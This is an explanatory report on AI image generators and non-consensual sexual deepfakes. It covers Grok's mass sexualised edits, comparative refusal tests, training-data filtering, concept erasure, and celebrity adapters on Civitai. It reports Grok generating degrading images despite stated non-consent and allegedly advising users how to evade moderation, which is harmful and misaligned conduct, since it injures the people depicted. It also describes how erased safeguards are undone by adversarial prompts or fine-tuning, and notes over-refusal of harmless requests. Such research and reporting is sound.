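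Because Designer was a hosted service, Microsoft could close the gap for every user within days, but the pictures had already spread by then. X was still trying to contain them and temporarily blocked searches for Swift's name. The case also shows that a generator's safeguards don't automatically carry over to another company's product. In ChatGPT, the checks around DALL·E 3 included a classifier that scanned finished images for public figures.

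### The same request to several generators

A company's written rules can differ from what its software does, so tests that put the same requests to several generators are more informative than the rules. Three such tests from late 2025 and early 2026 cover increasingly harmful requests.

In the mildest test, researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism asked six image and video generators to show 15 public figures at a protest. NewsGuard asked three generators for pictures of Epstein with each of Trump, Benjamin Netanyahu, Emmanuel Macron, Volodymyr Zelensky and Keir Starmer. In the harshest test, nine Reuters reporters uploaded clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions, according to The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent*. They invented stories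 in which the person in the photograph had not consented. The table shows how many requests produced a picture.

| Test | Grok | Meta | Gemini | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protest, 15 public figures, October 2025 (CJR) | all 15 | 14 | at least 5 | about half |
| Epstein with five politicians, February 2026 (The Star) | all 5 | – | 4 | none |
| Sexualised edits of real photographs, January 2026 (The Independent) | 45 of 55, then 29 of 43 | none | none | none |

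The protest test mainly measures whether a company blocks people by identity, since attending a protest is harmless and legal. Meta's only refusal was for Swift. ChatGPT depicted Kamala Harris, J.D. Vance and all the candidates for mayor of New York, but refused to depict about half of the 15 figures. Those refusals are hard to call a safety success, because many people have good reasons to want such a picture. OpenAI's Sora app was the strictest and depicted only people who had opted in.

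The Epstein test is closer to the harm that worries people, because a realistic picture of a politician with a notorious sex offender amounts to an accusation. ChatGPT refused all five requests, with the message that it could not show real people in "scenarios that imply sexual abuse". Its stated reason was the scene, as a context rule requires. Gemini refused only the request for Trump and made pictures of the other four at parties, on a private jet and on a beach. That looks more like special treatment for one man than a judgement about the scene, although a single refusal could also be chance.

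All the companies except xAI refused the sexualised edits, which suggests that it is technically possible to filter such edits, at least when the requests are this direct. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama usually added a warning about consent. The reporters did not ask any generator for full nudity or explicit sex acts, so the results concern pictures in bikinis and degrading poses.

NewsGuard also tested Google's Nano Banana Pro alone, shortly after its release in November 2025. Chomnalez and Rubinson gave it 30 false claims that had recently spread online, five on each of six subjects, including health, American politics and Russian influence operations. The model made a picture for every claim on the first attempt, including all nine prompts that involved public figures. With no refusals in 30 requests, the true refusal rate for claims like these could still be as high as about 10%, but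 is unlikely to be much higher.

The generator also put real people into pictures when the prompts did not name them. When asked for an MSNBC news broadcast about an invented Israeli assassination threat, it showed the presenter Nicolle Wallace. For another claim, it supplied the name of a restaurant chain's chief executive. A filter that searches prompts for names would have missed both cases.

Like OpenAI's own tests, these tests don't measure how often the services fail in everyday use. The samples were small, and no test included a matched set of harmless requests to measure over-refusal. The results also become outdated quickly. A researcher testing Gemini in September 2025 and another testing it in late October would have reached opposite conclusions. But the Brennan Center's October 2026 tests found little improvement at most companies.

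### Grok before the flood

Grok has been permissive since it first generated images. On 13 August 2024 xAI gave it an image feature built on Black Forest Labs' FLUX.1. Musk advertised the new version as the "most fun AI in the world". Within a week, NewsGuard (2024) reported that Grok was at least 35% more likely than DALL·E or Midjourney to produce misleading pictures about major news topics for a malicious user. This figure is relative, so it could mean 27% compared with 20%, or 81% compared with 60%.

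FLUX.1 also shows that the generator alone determines little about what a hosted service allows. xAI offered FLUX.1 as a hosted service and could have added checks like those OpenAI had built around DALL·E 3. Later that year, xAI replaced FLUX.1 with its own model, Aurora, and Grok remained permissive.

Over the following year, xAI made it easier to use Grok on other people's photographs. Roboin's *How to prevent your images from being edited with Grok* (2025) reports that by April 2025 users of X's mobile app could press and hold a picture in a post and edit it with Grok. In August the company offered Grok Imagine, which made images and videos, with a "Spicy" mode for sexual content. A complaint from the Consumer Federation of America (2025) describes Grok Imagine's age check on phones as a pop-up asking for the user's year of birth, with 2000 already selected.

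Grok Imagine was then a separate app with some obstacles to using photographs of real people, according to the Consumer Federation of America's *Renewed and Updated Request for Investigation and Enforcement into Grok* (2026). In December 2025 X added an "Edit image" button to its website. The button appeared when users moved the mouse over any picture, including other people's, and users had no setting to turn it off for their own. Users could also reply to a post, mention Grok's account and describe the change they wanted, and Grok would publish the result in the same conversation.

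### How many images, and how researchers counted them

On 31 December Musk shared a picture of himself in a bikini, made with Grok, and requests rose sharply. Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images between that day and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days, according to the New York Times article *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026). In many cases users had asked Grok to undress women or children in real photographs, or to put them in bikinis or sexual poses.

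Two teams estimated how many of the images were sexualised. The New York Times analysed 525,000 pictures from the first week of January. It used one AI model to detect women and another to classify pictures as sexual, and journalists checked a selection by hand. The newspaper concluded that at least 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, were sexualised pictures of women.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a group that campaigns against online hate and disinformation, took a random sample of 20,000 pictures from 29 December to 8 January and sorted them with the help of AI. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, 12,995 of them (about 65%) were sexualised. The group applied that share to roughly 4.6 million pictures and estimated that 3,002,712 were sexualised.

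Sampling error adds very little uncertainty to the estimate of three million. With a random sample of 20,000, a share of 65% has a margin of error of about 0.7 percentage points, or some 30,000 pictures. The choice of what to count matters far more. The CCDH counted pictures of men, women and children, and included anyone in swimwear or underwear, whereas the New York Times counted only women. Neither team could establish how many of the people had consented, or how many were invented. Three million is therefore an estimate of sexualised images, and the number of non-consensual ones must be lower by an unknown amount.

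The estimate for children is less precise. The CCDH found 101 sexualised images of people who appeared to be children in its sample and scaled this up to about 23,000. Sampling error gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, which does not account for mistakes in judging age from a picture.

Independent evidence supports the general scale. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), from the research group AI Forensics, used an AI model to classify 20,000 pictures that Grok made for about 8,500 users between 25 December and 1 January. People in minimal clothing appeared in 53% of the pictures, and 81% of those people appeared to be women. Multiplying the two gives 43%, close to the New York Times' 41%. Bloomberg, cited by Social Media Today, estimated that Grok was at one stage making about 6,700 suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour. The CCDH's total averages about 11,400 an hour over eleven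 days.

A much lower figure comes from Copyleaks, a company that sells AI detection, which identified about one non-consensual sexualised image a minute on 31 December, according to Indicator. Copyleaks called this conservative and counted only images in the stream it observed, so the figure is better read as a minimum than as a competing estimate.

AI Forensics found recognisable public figures in only 6% of the images, though its software probably missed minor influencers. Even a perfect block on public figures would not have prevented the great majority of the pictures. The targets were largely people who had posted photographs of themselves. Conger and colleagues describe one woman who demanded on 5 January that Grok delete a sexualised picture it had made of her without her permission.

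The Centre for Information Resilience's *Grok'd* found that 72% of the requests it analysed concerned women, and 98% of those were sexualised. Of the requests about men, 66% were sexualised, and others aimed to humiliate them by making them look infantile or grotesque, or by dressing them as terrorists. A filter designed only to detect nudity would miss many of these.

### What xAI changed and whether it worked

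xAI's first major restriction concerned who could make images. On 8 January X limited image requests to Grok's account to users who paid for premium features, which greatly reduced the number of pictures. But paying customers could still ask for the same things.

On 14 January X announced technical measures to stop anyone, including subscribers, from using the account to edit images of real people into "revealing clothing such as bikinis", according to DW. X also began to block the generation of some such images in places where the law forbids them. On the same day Musk wrote that Grok, with adult content enabled, should allow upper-body nudity of "imaginary adult humans (not real ones)", according to *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026).

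Musk's distinction is hard to apply to uploaded pictures because software can't reliably tell whether an unknown woman in a portrait exists. xAI could treat every uploaded face as real. This would protect private people and have little downside, since few users have a pressing need to undress invented people in uploaded pictures.

The January measures worked best on X, where the images were public. Conger and colleagues found that Grok's account there then mostly ignored requests to show women in bikinis, although it still put them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The restrictions did not cover Grok's separate app or website, where users could continue to make sexual content in private. The decline on X spared some victims public humiliation, but it doesn't show how many people moved to the app.

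The Reuters test covered this period. In the first batch, from 14 to 16 January, Grok produced sexualised pictures for 45 of 55 prompts (82%). In the second, on 27 and 28 January, it did so for 29 of 43 (67%). Samples this small could easily produce such a difference by chance, and Reuters could not determine whether xAI had changed anything between the batches.

Grok made the pictures even though the reporters told it that the person had not consented. In 31 of the first 45 successful requests, they had also warned that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had said that they would use the picture to degrade the person. Across both batches, 24 prompts failed, but only seven of them produced a message describing the request as inappropriate. The others produced errors, no response, or pictures of somebody else, so some of the apparent refusals may have been technical faults.

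Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* (2026) likewise judged the measures flimsy, because they stopped some obvious requests but other wordings still worked. The Centre for Information Resilience had argued that blocking key phrases could quickly reduce the abuse, because many users copied nearly identical prompts from one another. Both can be right, since a phrase filter can stop a large part of a mass trend in which most participants put in little effort, but do little against a person determined to humiliate a particular colleague.

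In March 2026, without a public announcement, X added a switch that lets people stop Grok from altering pictures they upload. Engadget's *You can (sort of) block Grok from editing your uploaded photos* describes the protection as partial. It covers only a person's own uploads, so it can't help a woman whose former partner posts her photograph. In April X introduced a photo editor for people composing their own posts. Engadget's *X has a slightly more functional photo editor now* (2026) contrasts this with the earlier arrangement, in which anyone could request an edit by replying to someone else's post.

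Journalists were still finding sexual fakes in June, five months after the January measures. WIRED reported that Grok was generating deepfake nudes from users' prompts, according to Social Media Today. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) adds that the platform was still hosting sexualised fakes of famous women. These reports show that the safeguards still had gaps, but not whether the gaps had grown or shrunk.

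xAI itself has since changed hands and name. Musk's company SpaceX bought it in February and renamed the division SpaceX Super Intelligence in October, according to Claims Journal's *Virginia, Oregon Sue Musk's SpaceX Over Grok* (2026). On 23 November X's safety team said that neither X nor Grok allowed explicit images of real people made without consent, that the company had acted to block such prompts, and that the people responsible had worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards".

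Virginia's investigators reached a different conclusion. In a lawsuit filed that day, the state alleges that Grok's moderation was inconsistent and that the chatbot advised users how to avoid it. The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026) reports that Virginia and Oregon both allege that Grok can still make such images. These are one side's claims in an unresolved case, and Virginia has an interest in presenting the worst results, but they agree with what Reuters found in January and WIRED in June. As of early December 2026, xAI forbids explicit fakes of real people, as its competitors do, but the available tests suggest that it enforces the rule much less reliably than they do.

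### Why a hosted service produced so many

xAI could have refused these requests to Grok but usually didn't. The result for the person in the photograph was the same as with the open-weight generators that draw much of the concern, except that Grok also published the image.

Ease of use seems to matter more to scale than how explicit the available pictures can be. Cui and colleagues found about 590 sexual fakes a day on the forum they studied, mostly made with open-weight models. By the New York Times' lower estimate, Grok posted about 200,000 sexualised pictures of women a day. Most were milder than the forum's material, but if only one in a hundred was comparable, Grok still produced more than three times as many as the forum. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest sites for sexual deepfakes, held 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023, according to research cited by Conger and colleagues.

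A user of X only needed to type one sentence under a photograph, whereas a person who wants to use an open-weight model has to find it, install it and own a suitable computer, or find an application that somebody else has built. The victim, the tool and the audience were all on the same site, and everyone who saw a published picture could learn about the feature from it. The prompts were also visible, so people could copy them without learning anything about image generation.

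Publicity and imitation probably explain most of the rise in images. X's mobile app had offered editing for months, and the website's button appeared before Musk's picture, but the number of images rose fourteenfold after he shared it. Nothing indicates that the generator improved by a similar amount on New Year's Eve. Musk isn't responsible for the whole increase, because the trend had started in late December and might have grown without him. The fall after 8 January also suggests that the technology wasn't the main cause, since X sharply reduced the volume by charging for access before it changed what paying users could request.

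Even when a hosted service's filters fail, its operator can find out who made a picture, which is an important advantage over open-weight generators. SpaceX is suing at least two people in the United States whom it accuses of using Grok to make sexual images of children. Both safeguards depend entirely on the company being willing to refuse requests and to use its records to identify users.

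## Restrictions built into open-weight models

xAI could tighten Grok's rules after release, but a developer that publishes its weights has to decide on its restrictions beforehand. It can leave pictures or names out of the training data, retrain the finished model to forget a subject, and attach a filter and a licence.

### Leaving pictures out of the training data

Removing nude pictures from a model's training data should make it harder for the model to generate them. Developers usually change many things between versions, so the effect of filtering was difficult to isolate until Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled test in *No Safe Dose*. They trained the same model on collections of 100,000 to 8 million pictures, of which zero to 9.6% were unsafe. They then generated 10,000 pictures with each trained version and used four classifiers to identify unsafe ones. How often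 a version produced unsafe pictures depended on the share of unsafe pictures in its training data, not their number. Removing them did not measurably reduce image quality or how well pictures matched their prompts.

The lead author works at Black Forest Labs, which filters its own data and has an interest in showing that filtering works. But even after the researchers removed every training picture that any of the four classifiers had flagged, 13.6% of the model's output was still unsafe. When they trained on real pictures instead of synthetic ones, the figure was 23.1%. Some of this may be classifier error. A model can also combine things it learned separately, and it can learn a good deal about bodies from pictures of beaches, swimwear and marble statues.

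Stability AI tried filtering at full scale with Stable Diffusion 2.0, released in November 2022. Training took 150,000 processor-hours. In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) gave versions 1.4 and 2.0 4,703 test prompts. A nudity detector found exposed body parts in 796 pictures from version 1.4 and 417 from version 2.0. Users complained that the new model's pictures were worse. The controlled test suggests that filtering need not make pictures worse, although its largest collection was tiny compared with the five billion pictures that Stability AI started from.

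Filtering still works after download because the model file contains no hidden ability for a user to switch back on. But a user can add the missing subject by training the model further, as Kamachee and colleagues acknowledge. Filtering therefore makes misuse harder, because a person has to train an adapter or find one someone else has made instead of just typing a prompt.

### Leaving out names

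A developer could also keep the photographs and delete people's names from the captions. The model would then learn from a picture of a president what a man at a lectern looks like, without linking his face to his name. This restriction too would remain after users download the model, and it would stop them from generating a famous person just by typing the name.

Deleting names would hinder anyone with a good reason to name a real person. A teacher who asked for Abraham Lincoln at Gettysburg might get an image of someone else. The software would also make mistakes with places and objects named after people, such as Washington or the Ferris wheel. Deleting names wouldn't stop people from creating a likeness with an adapter or an uploaded photograph, since both supply the face directly. Black Forest Labs doesn't list name deletion among its safeguards.

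The response to Stable Diffusion 2.0 gives some idea of how users would react. One Reddit user quoted by Kamachee and colleagues called it "pretty poor for celebrities, artists, and NSFW content". The adult-content filter probably doesn't explain the poor images of celebrities, since most photographs of famous people are not explicit. A more likely cause is the model's new text encoder, which was trained on different captions.

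### Erasing a subject from a finished model

A developer who discovers a problem in a finished model can use concept erasure, which briefly retrains the model so that it no longer produces a chosen subject. This is cheaper than training the model again from the start, which few developers can afford. The method that Gandikota and colleagues published in 2023 needs only the subject's name, not pictures of it.

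Early versions of Stable Diffusion work by estimating the noise in a partly noisy picture. The researchers made a copy of the model and trained the copy to meet this target:

ε_θ(x_t, c, t) ← ε_θ\*(x_t, t) − η[ε_θ\*(x_t, c, t) − ε_θ\*(x_t, t)]

Here x_t is the noisy picture, t the noise level and c the name of the subject. The original model, with fixed parameters θ\*, estimates the noise twice, once with the name as the prompt and once with no prompt. The difference, in square brackets, is the effect of the name. A generator normally scales up this difference and adds it so that the picture fits the prompt. The erasure target instead subtracts the difference, multiplied by η, so the copy, with parameters θ, learns to move away from the subject.

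Suppose that for one number in the picture, the original model estimates 0.20 with no prompt and 0.50 with the prompt "Van Gogh", a difference of 0.30. With η set to 1, the copy's target is 0.20 − 0.30 = −0.10, which is the same distance from the unprompted estimate in the opposite direction. Training towards this target takes 1,000 steps and uses noisy pictures that the copy generates.

The result depends on which parameters the developer retrains. Retraining only those through which the prompt enters the image network removes the subject mainly when a prompt names it, which worked well for artists' styles. Retraining the other parameters removes the subject however the user words the request. This suits nudity, but erasing Van Gogh's style this way also degraded other artists' styles.

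The 2023 paper claimed that nobody could get around the erasure, even with access to the weights. Later research, some of it by the same people, has not supported this. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) points out that a method may make the model less likely to produce the subject at all, or may only interfere with the way the model guides a picture towards it. The paper describes a tension between limiting side effects and resisting prompts designed to bring the subject back.

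### Erasing famous faces

Faces are easier to erase than nudity. In *GEM*, Grebe, Braun and colleagues (2026) removed Albert Einstein and, separately, Angela Merkel from FLUX.1 [dev]. Their method pulls the model's estimates towards those for a harmless prompt and pushes them away from the original ones. They then used an AI model to check 100 new pictures for the erased person. To measure side effects, they also tested whether it still recognised Nelson Mandela, Hillary Clinton and Barack Obama in pictures meant to show them.

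The table compares GEM with three earlier methods, including ESD, the 2023 method described above. The last column comes from a separate test in which the researchers erased nudity from the model and then asked for it plainly. All figures are percentages of pictures.

| Method | Einstein recognised after erasure | Other three still recognised | Merkel recognised after erasure | Other three still recognised | Nudity after erasing nudity |
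|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 77 |
| ESD | 1 | 55 | 0 | 68 | 56 |
| UCE | 0 | 77 | 0 | 73 | 73 |
| EraseFlow | 2 | 58 | 0 | 17 | 42 |
| GEM | 1 | 83 | 0 | 75 | 10 |

Every method removed the chosen face almost completely, in between 12 seconds and about six and a half minutes, but UCE, the fastest, barely reduced nudity. One likely reason is that a famous person has a name and a fairly constant face, whereas thousands of prompts and scenes can lead to nudity.

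The main drawback is that erasing one person can damage the likenesses of others. Even with GEM, erasing Merkel left one in four pictures of the other three politicians unrecognisable. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) explains that a model's knowledge of different people rests on a shared structure for faces, so removing one person can easily change the rest. Its method tries to isolate what is particular to the target. When used to erase Bruce Lee, it changed pictures of Tom Cruise less than half as much as an earlier method did.

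A developer that wanted to protect public figures would have to erase many at once. *TEA* (Farashah, Shi and colleagues, 2026) erased ten celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4 by retraining only the text encoder, so that its output for a prompt with a celebrity's name resembled its output for a prompt without the name. Software then recognised the erased celebrities in fewer than 1% of pictures, but its recognition of 100 other celebrities also fell, from 89.8% to 82.6%. That loss is modest for ten names, but it may not stay modest for the thousands of people on a typical blocklist.

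Some methods look better than they are because a picture without a face counts as a success. In the same tests, about a third of ESD's pictures of erased celebrities contained no detectable face, whereas TEA's pictures still showed a person at least 96.8% of the time. When the researchers used the model's own parameters to search for prompts that would bring the celebrities back, they succeeded for 46 of 50 pictures with ESD but only two of 50 with TEA.

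These tests of erasing faces all used text prompts. Erasing a face, like deleting names, doesn't help when a user uploads a photograph, or when the target is a private person whose face the model never learned.

Grebe and colleagues also warn that the same technique could be used to suppress lawful expression or remove political and cultural content, and they urge developers to disclose what they erase. Someone who downloads a model can't simply read a list of missing subjects from the weights. A government could require a developer to erase a dissident or a massacre from a model, and users might notice only that it draws certain things badly.

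### Whether the restrictions last

Retraining an open-weight model for a harmless purpose can undo its safety restrictions. Most people who retrain these models have such a purpose. A studio may want its own cartoon style, for example, or a hospital may want realistic medical scans. In *SPQR*, Alam, Saadi and colleagues (2025) took models that had been modified to prevent unsafe images, retrained them on harmless data, and then gave them harmful prompts. Many produced unsafe images again, while their image quality held steady or improved, so a company that checked only quality would miss the problem.

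After retraining on general data, the eleven methods tested on Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored from 0.15 to 0.98 out of 1 for robustness. The scores are more useful for ranking the methods than for measuring how much unsafe content returned, because under the published formula a model whose safety didn't change would score 0.5.

He, Liu and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion for Stable Diffusion and FLUX in *How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?*. Several kinds of edits, including the removal of unsafe content, generally didn't survive later training, even when that training was unrelated to the edit. This is to be expected, because ordinary training rewards the model for learning the new material and doesn't penalise it for losing an earlier correction. Filtered models have the same weakness. Friedrich and colleagues found that later training on entirely safe pictures raised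 the share of unsafe images by 8.7 percentage points.

If harmless training can restore what a developer removed, so can training meant to restore it. Neither Farashah and colleagues nor Grebe and colleagues tested their methods against such deliberate training. Some newer methods aim to resist it. Kamachee and colleagues cite one that withstood up to 2,500 steps of training on sexual pictures while still letting the model learn harmless subjects. That would deter a casual user, but a determined one can keep training or choose another model.

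### Filters and licences

Stable Diffusion's filter, which users could switch off, replaced any picture it classified as explicit with a black one. Such filters also block some legitimate pictures, and how many depends heavily on the detector. Farashah and colleagues ran two detectors on the same FLUX.1 [dev] pictures, made from prompts designed to produce nudity. One flagged 67.9% of them and the other 11.5%. After the researchers had erased nudity from the model, the stricter detector still flagged clothed people with bare shoulders or midriffs, so using it as a filter would block many holiday pictures.

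Black Forest Labs' licences require businesses to run filters only when they use its most capable open models. It released the larger FLUX.2 models, [dev] and the 9-billion-parameter versions of [klein], under a non-commercial licence that allows free personal and research use. The two smallest models, the 4-billion-parameter versions of [klein], are under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that allows commercial use and has no rules about what people may depict.

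| | FLUX.2 [dev] and [klein] 9B | FLUX.2 [klein] 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | Non-commercial | Apache 2.0 |
| Free commercial use | No | Yes |
| Must users run a filter? | Yes | No |
| Restrictions in the weights | Yes | Yes |

The 4B model's licence doesn't require a filter, even though Black Forest Labs expects its smallest models to be the most widely used on people's own computers. A licence is hardest to enforce there, and for private users the company relies on the restrictions built into the weights. It reports that the [klein] models had the fewest weaknesses of the family. The lack of a filter requirement matters more for businesses. A company that builds a photo app on the 4B model without a filter hasn't broken the licence, so Black Forest Labs has lost its simplest ground for complaint.

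The company adds provenance metadata to images generated on its own servers. For its open models, it can only point other developers to the metadata standard, which anyone running a model on their own computer can ignore.

### The FLUX.2 evaluation

In February 2026 Black Forest Labs published results from tests it had commissioned from an outside firm, Cinder. Before each of the five FLUX.2 releases, testers tried to make the models produce non-consensual intimate imagery or sexual images of children. They used about 3,800 prompts, some direct and some disguised. They also uploaded photographs and asked for sexual alterations, a test that the academic studies of face erasure did not include. Human reviewers labelled the results, and an image of an adult counted only if the person was undressed and still identifiable.

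The FLUX.2 models had over ten times fewer vulnerabilities than other popular open-weight models, including some from Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Tencent's Hunyuan Image 3.0 did worst. Retraining before release had cut the vulnerabilities of the FLUX.2 models by 77% to 98% compared with earlier versions, leaving 2 to 23 successful attacks for every 100 before.

This is the best evidence that a developer can make a competitive open-weight model much less useful for fake nudes at release. Cinder did the testing, but Black Forest Labs paid for it, chose the competitors and published the results. The company gave failure rates relative to the worst model, so readers can't tell how often any model failed. Competitors that couldn't edit photographs received only text prompts, so the models didn't all face the same test.

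The firm did not test models that someone had altered after release. Black Forest Labs expects its safeguards to make models harder to alter by raising the skill, data and computing power required. This is plausible, but the research on later training casts doubt on how much harder it would be. Follow-up tests with Cinder suggested that ordinary moderation could remove nearly all the remaining failures, though only where a business chooses to run it.

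The company wanted the comparison partly to judge marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what existing tools make possible. Marginal risk is reasonable to consider, but it sets a low standard when existing tools are unsafe. A model can be ten times safer than its competitors and still produce many fakes if enough people use it.

The evaluation covered only sexual content, so it doesn't show how readily FLUX.2 would generate an image of a real senator in handcuffs. None of the safeguards the company describes building into the weights would prevent such an image.

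### What other developers disclose

Other leading developers have disclosed much less. The most systematic comparison, by Kamachee and colleagues, covers the technical reports and licences of ten popular families of open-weight video generators. Alibaba had one sentence on filtering sexual content from the training data for its Wan models, and their licence had nothing about non-consensual intimate imagery. Tencent's report on HunyuanVideo did not mention filtering, but one bullet point in the model's licence forbade such imagery. Stability AI's licences for its two models had longer provisions on it.

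Five of the ten licences mentioned non-consensual intimate imagery. None of the developers reported retraining a model to suppress sexual content, or testing what happens after someone alters the weights. The researchers wrote to all ten and received one brief reply, from the developers of CogVideoX, who said they had filtered some data and run some tests. Developers may do more than they report, and the search covered only documents in English, so it may have missed some from Chinese companies. The comparison covered only safeguards against sexual content, so it doesn't show whether any developer limits realistic pictures of real people who are clothed.

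Alibaba and Tencent may apply different rules to their image models, Qwen-Image and HunyuanImage. The FLUX.2 evaluation is a better guide to how these models behave, though it comes from a competitor and predates Qwen-Image-2.1. Some newer image models, such as Ant Group's Ming-Image-0.2-Design, have licences that list no forbidden uses.

Developers also rarely report releasing a model in stages, and none of the ten did. A company could first offer the model on its own servers, watch how people misuse it, correct what it can and only then publish the weights. This takes time and money, so it is harder for a university group than for Alibaba. But it is the only way for a developer to learn from real users before publishing the weights, which it cannot undo.

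### Whether developers' choices shape misuse

Kamachee and colleagues argue that these choices largely determine which models people misuse. In their view, a developer foreseeably contributes to abuse if it trains a realistic model on poorly filtered data, adds no effective safeguards and publishes the weights. They first cite the contrast between DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion in 2022, but those models differed in both access and training data.

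Stable Diffusion 2.0 helps to separate the two causes because it had open weights but filtered training data. On the model-sharing site Civitai, the researchers found 128 search results for sexual pictures made with the 2.x versions, compared with at least 179,345 for 1.x and 300,000 for SDXL, a later version that Stability AI seems to have trained on sexual content again. They also counted 186 adapted models with sexual tags for 2.x, compared with 37,075 for 1.x and 19,015 for SDXL.

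Much of that difference, however, reflects how few people used 2.x for anything. The researchers report 0.49 sexual models for every non-sexual one for 1.x, and 0.20 for 2.x. This implies about 75,700 non-sexual models for 1.x but only about 930 for 2.x, so non-sexual use was also about 80 times lower, compared with about 200 times lower for sexual use. Filtering seems to have changed what people did with the model, but its most visible effect was to help drive them away from it. Many could keep using version 1.5, so the total number of sexual fakes probably fell by much less than the number of sexual models.

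The researchers then looked at video models in late 2025. They counted search results on three general and three sexual Reddit forums, on Civitai, and on a site that archives Civitai's models. They divided each model family's share of the sexual results by its share of the other results. A ratio above 1 means people used the model disproportionately for sexual content. The table shows five of the ten families.

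| Model family | Reddit | Adapted models | Videos on Civitai | Reported filtering of sexual training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x (Alibaba) | 2.54 | 1.50 | 1.04 | One sentence |
| Stable Video Diffusion (Stability AI) | 1.90 | 0.89 | – | None |
| HunyuanVideo (Tencent) | 0.70 | 0.67 | 1.48 | None |
| LTX-Video (Lightricks) | 0.04 | 2.33 | 0.17 | None |
| Mochi 1 (Genmo) | 0.05 | 0.05 | – | None |

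Wan and Stable Video Diffusion together accounted for about 86% of the results on the sexual Reddit forums, and Wan accounted for 94% of the sexual videos on Civitai. But Wan also accounted for 91% of the other videos on Civitai, so nearly everyone there used it. The researchers name the first four families in the table as disproportionately sexual, but only Wan has a ratio above 1 in every column.

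The figures fit the claim about developers' choices less well. Genmo reported no safeguards for Mochi 1, but people hardly used it for sexual content, while Wan became the favourite for such content even though Alibaba reported filtering its data. The researchers think Alibaba's filter was weak, and it may have been, but quality, speed and popularity probably matter too. A comparison of ten models can't separate these causes.

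The study also measures sexual content in general rather than images of real people who didn't consent. The researchers chose this proxy because searching for the abusive material itself raises ethical and legal problems. They acknowledge that the proxy includes cartoons, though they saw no sign that cartoons explained the pattern for the video models. It also includes realistic videos of invented people and of people who consented. If a model is good at anatomy but poor at keeping a face recognisable, the proxy will overstate its role in abuse.

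Wan also appeared to be the most common model behind the forum videos that Cui and colleagues studied. Those videos were sexual fakes of real people, so the finding supports the proxy in the most important case.

Kamachee and colleagues argue that restricting new models can reduce harm even though the old ones will never disappear, which is the strongest objection to restrictions. They say that obstacles reduce harm even when determined people can get past them, and that many of those responsible are teenagers with little technical skill. They cite online piracy, where removing links to pirated copies from search results raised legal sales by 11% to 14%, although the copies were still available elsewhere.

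The comparison holds for someone who acts on impulse. It is weaker for nudifier applications, because one skilled person can retrain a model for thousands of customers, who never have to do it themselves. Restrictions in the weights therefore work best when altered versions are hard to find. They should also become more useful as old models fall further behind, because someone who wants a more convincing fake than Stable Diffusion 1.5 can make has to start from a newer model, and the developer of that model can still decide what it learns.

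## The sites that share models: what they host and what they forbid

People who want an adapter of a celebrity rarely need to train one, because someone else usually has. Civitai is a leading site for sharing image models. By the end of 2024, 2,804 accounts had published all the celebrity models on the site, and users had downloaded those models almost 15 million times. Civitai can't see what people generate on their own computers, but it chooses which files the public can find on its site, so it can limit misuse even after a developer has released a model's weights.

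### Fifteen million downloads

Hawkins and colleagues got these figures by collecting the public record of every model that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity". They found 34,439, of which 80% also had a LoRA tag. Uploads jumped in August 2024, the month FLUX.1 came out, and reached almost 2,400 in December. The average model had about 430 downloads, but the 100 most popular together had 1.4 million, nearly a tenth of the total. Of those 100, 97 depicted women, mostly actresses and musicians.

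Uploaders choose their own tags, so the researchers also labelled models by hand. They searched Civitai and Hugging Face for models with Stable Diffusion or Flux in their names, dropped those with few downloads, and read the names and descriptions of the remaining 15,349. About 2,080 were meant to depict an identifiable person, and 96% of these depicted women. On Civitai, the models of women had 60 times as many downloads as the models of men.

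In this set, 44% of the Flux adapters that appeared on Civitai in December 2024 depicted real people. The set includes only adapters with at least 250 downloads, and an adapter for a film star probably reaches that number faster than one for an obscure drawing style, so the share among all new Flux adapters may have been lower.

A separate count produced almost the same total. For *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, Wagner and Cetinic (2025) collected the records of 221,304 adapters in January 2025. Of these, 33,804 (15%) carried a "person of interest" flag, which marks models of real people. Wagner and Cetinic used language models to identify 8,243 different people from the file names. This method works only for people with a public record, so it would miss most private individuals.

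None of these figures shows how many fakes people made. One user may download an adapter and never open it, while another makes thousands of pictures with it. The count can also include downloads by programs that collect files automatically, and it misses copies passed between friends. Download counts also don't show what the pictures depicted. Uploaders tagged 4,998 of the celebrity models "sexy" but only 46 "nsfw", and Hawkins and colleagues generated no images themselves, for ethical reasons. The 15 million downloads are good evidence of widespread interest in depicting real people, but they don't show how many people were victims.

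Published adapters are also only some of those that exist. According to Kamachee and colleagues, Civitai reported that users trained 446,000 adapters on its site in 2024, about twice as many as Wagner and Cetinic found published on the whole site. Many of the unpublished ones were surely failed attempts, but some users must have kept adapters that worked private.

### Strict about pictures, lax about models

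In 2024 Civitai prohibited portraying real people "in any mature or suggestive context", and anyone could ask it to remove their likeness. But Hawkins and colleagues found that the prohibition applied to the pictures on display, such as the samples that advertise an adapter. Civitai didn't require the person's consent for the adapter itself. Someone who advertised an adapter of an actress with a picture of her in an evening dress broke no rule, even if the adapter could also produce nudes. One uploader explained that an adapter of an adult performer tended to produce explicit pictures because of its training data.

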